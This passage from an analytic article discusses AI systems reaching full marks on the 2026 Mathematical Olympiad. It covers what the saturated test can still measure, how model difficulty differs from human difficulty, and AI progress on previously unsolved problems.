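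RedNote's 42 is the only one in the table that official graders are known to have awarded. The total was not unusual. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were general-purpose products that anyone could pay to use, and Cline's best run of GPT-5.6 Sol cost $3.23. A user could apparently have matched RedNote's score for a few dollars, or somewhat more if it took several tries.

### What the test can still measure

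A test stops separating the best systems once several of them reach its maximum score. A system that solves each problem 99 per cent of the time fails a fifth as often as one that solves each 95 per cent of the time, which would matter a lot to anyone relying on its proofs. But the first would get a perfect score in about 94 per cent of Olympiads and the second in about 74 per cent, so a single 42 is weak evidence of which system produced it.

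Repeated runs can reveal differences between systems with equal scores, so Anthropic's four attempts per problem are more informative than another score of 42 would be. Cost and time can also distinguish such systems, but RedNote and Huawei have published neither.

The problems still distinguish well between models below the top level. In Cline's test, seven of the eight models got full marks on Problems 1, 4 and 5, but only two did on each of Problems 2, 3 and 6. Difficulty for models also differs from difficulty for people. The median contestant scored 2 points on Problem 5, which nearly every model solved, and 1 point on Problem 2, which only two models solved. A company developing a small or cheap model could therefore still learn something by testing it on the 2026 problems, provided that the solutions haven't leaked into the training data.

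How much we learn from a good result also depends on what we already knew. Epoch AI argued that Gemini Deep Think's success on 2025 IMO problems rated between 5 and 25 for difficulty was no surprise, because it had already solved a USA Mathematical Olympiad problem rated 30 on the same scale. By the end of July 2026, a full score was no surprise either. Other school olympiads are in a similar position, since the Humanize harness also got 30 out of 30 on the 2026 physics olympiad and 600 out of 600 on the informatics one, with either model.

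Meanwhile, AI systems had moved on to problems without known solutions. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls these low-hanging fruit, and one was an old question from a Chinese team selection test. By August, according to Willison (2026), OpenAI had used an unreleased model to solve the ten problems in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* for under $2,000 each. The main question in each had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had paid to attempt without success.
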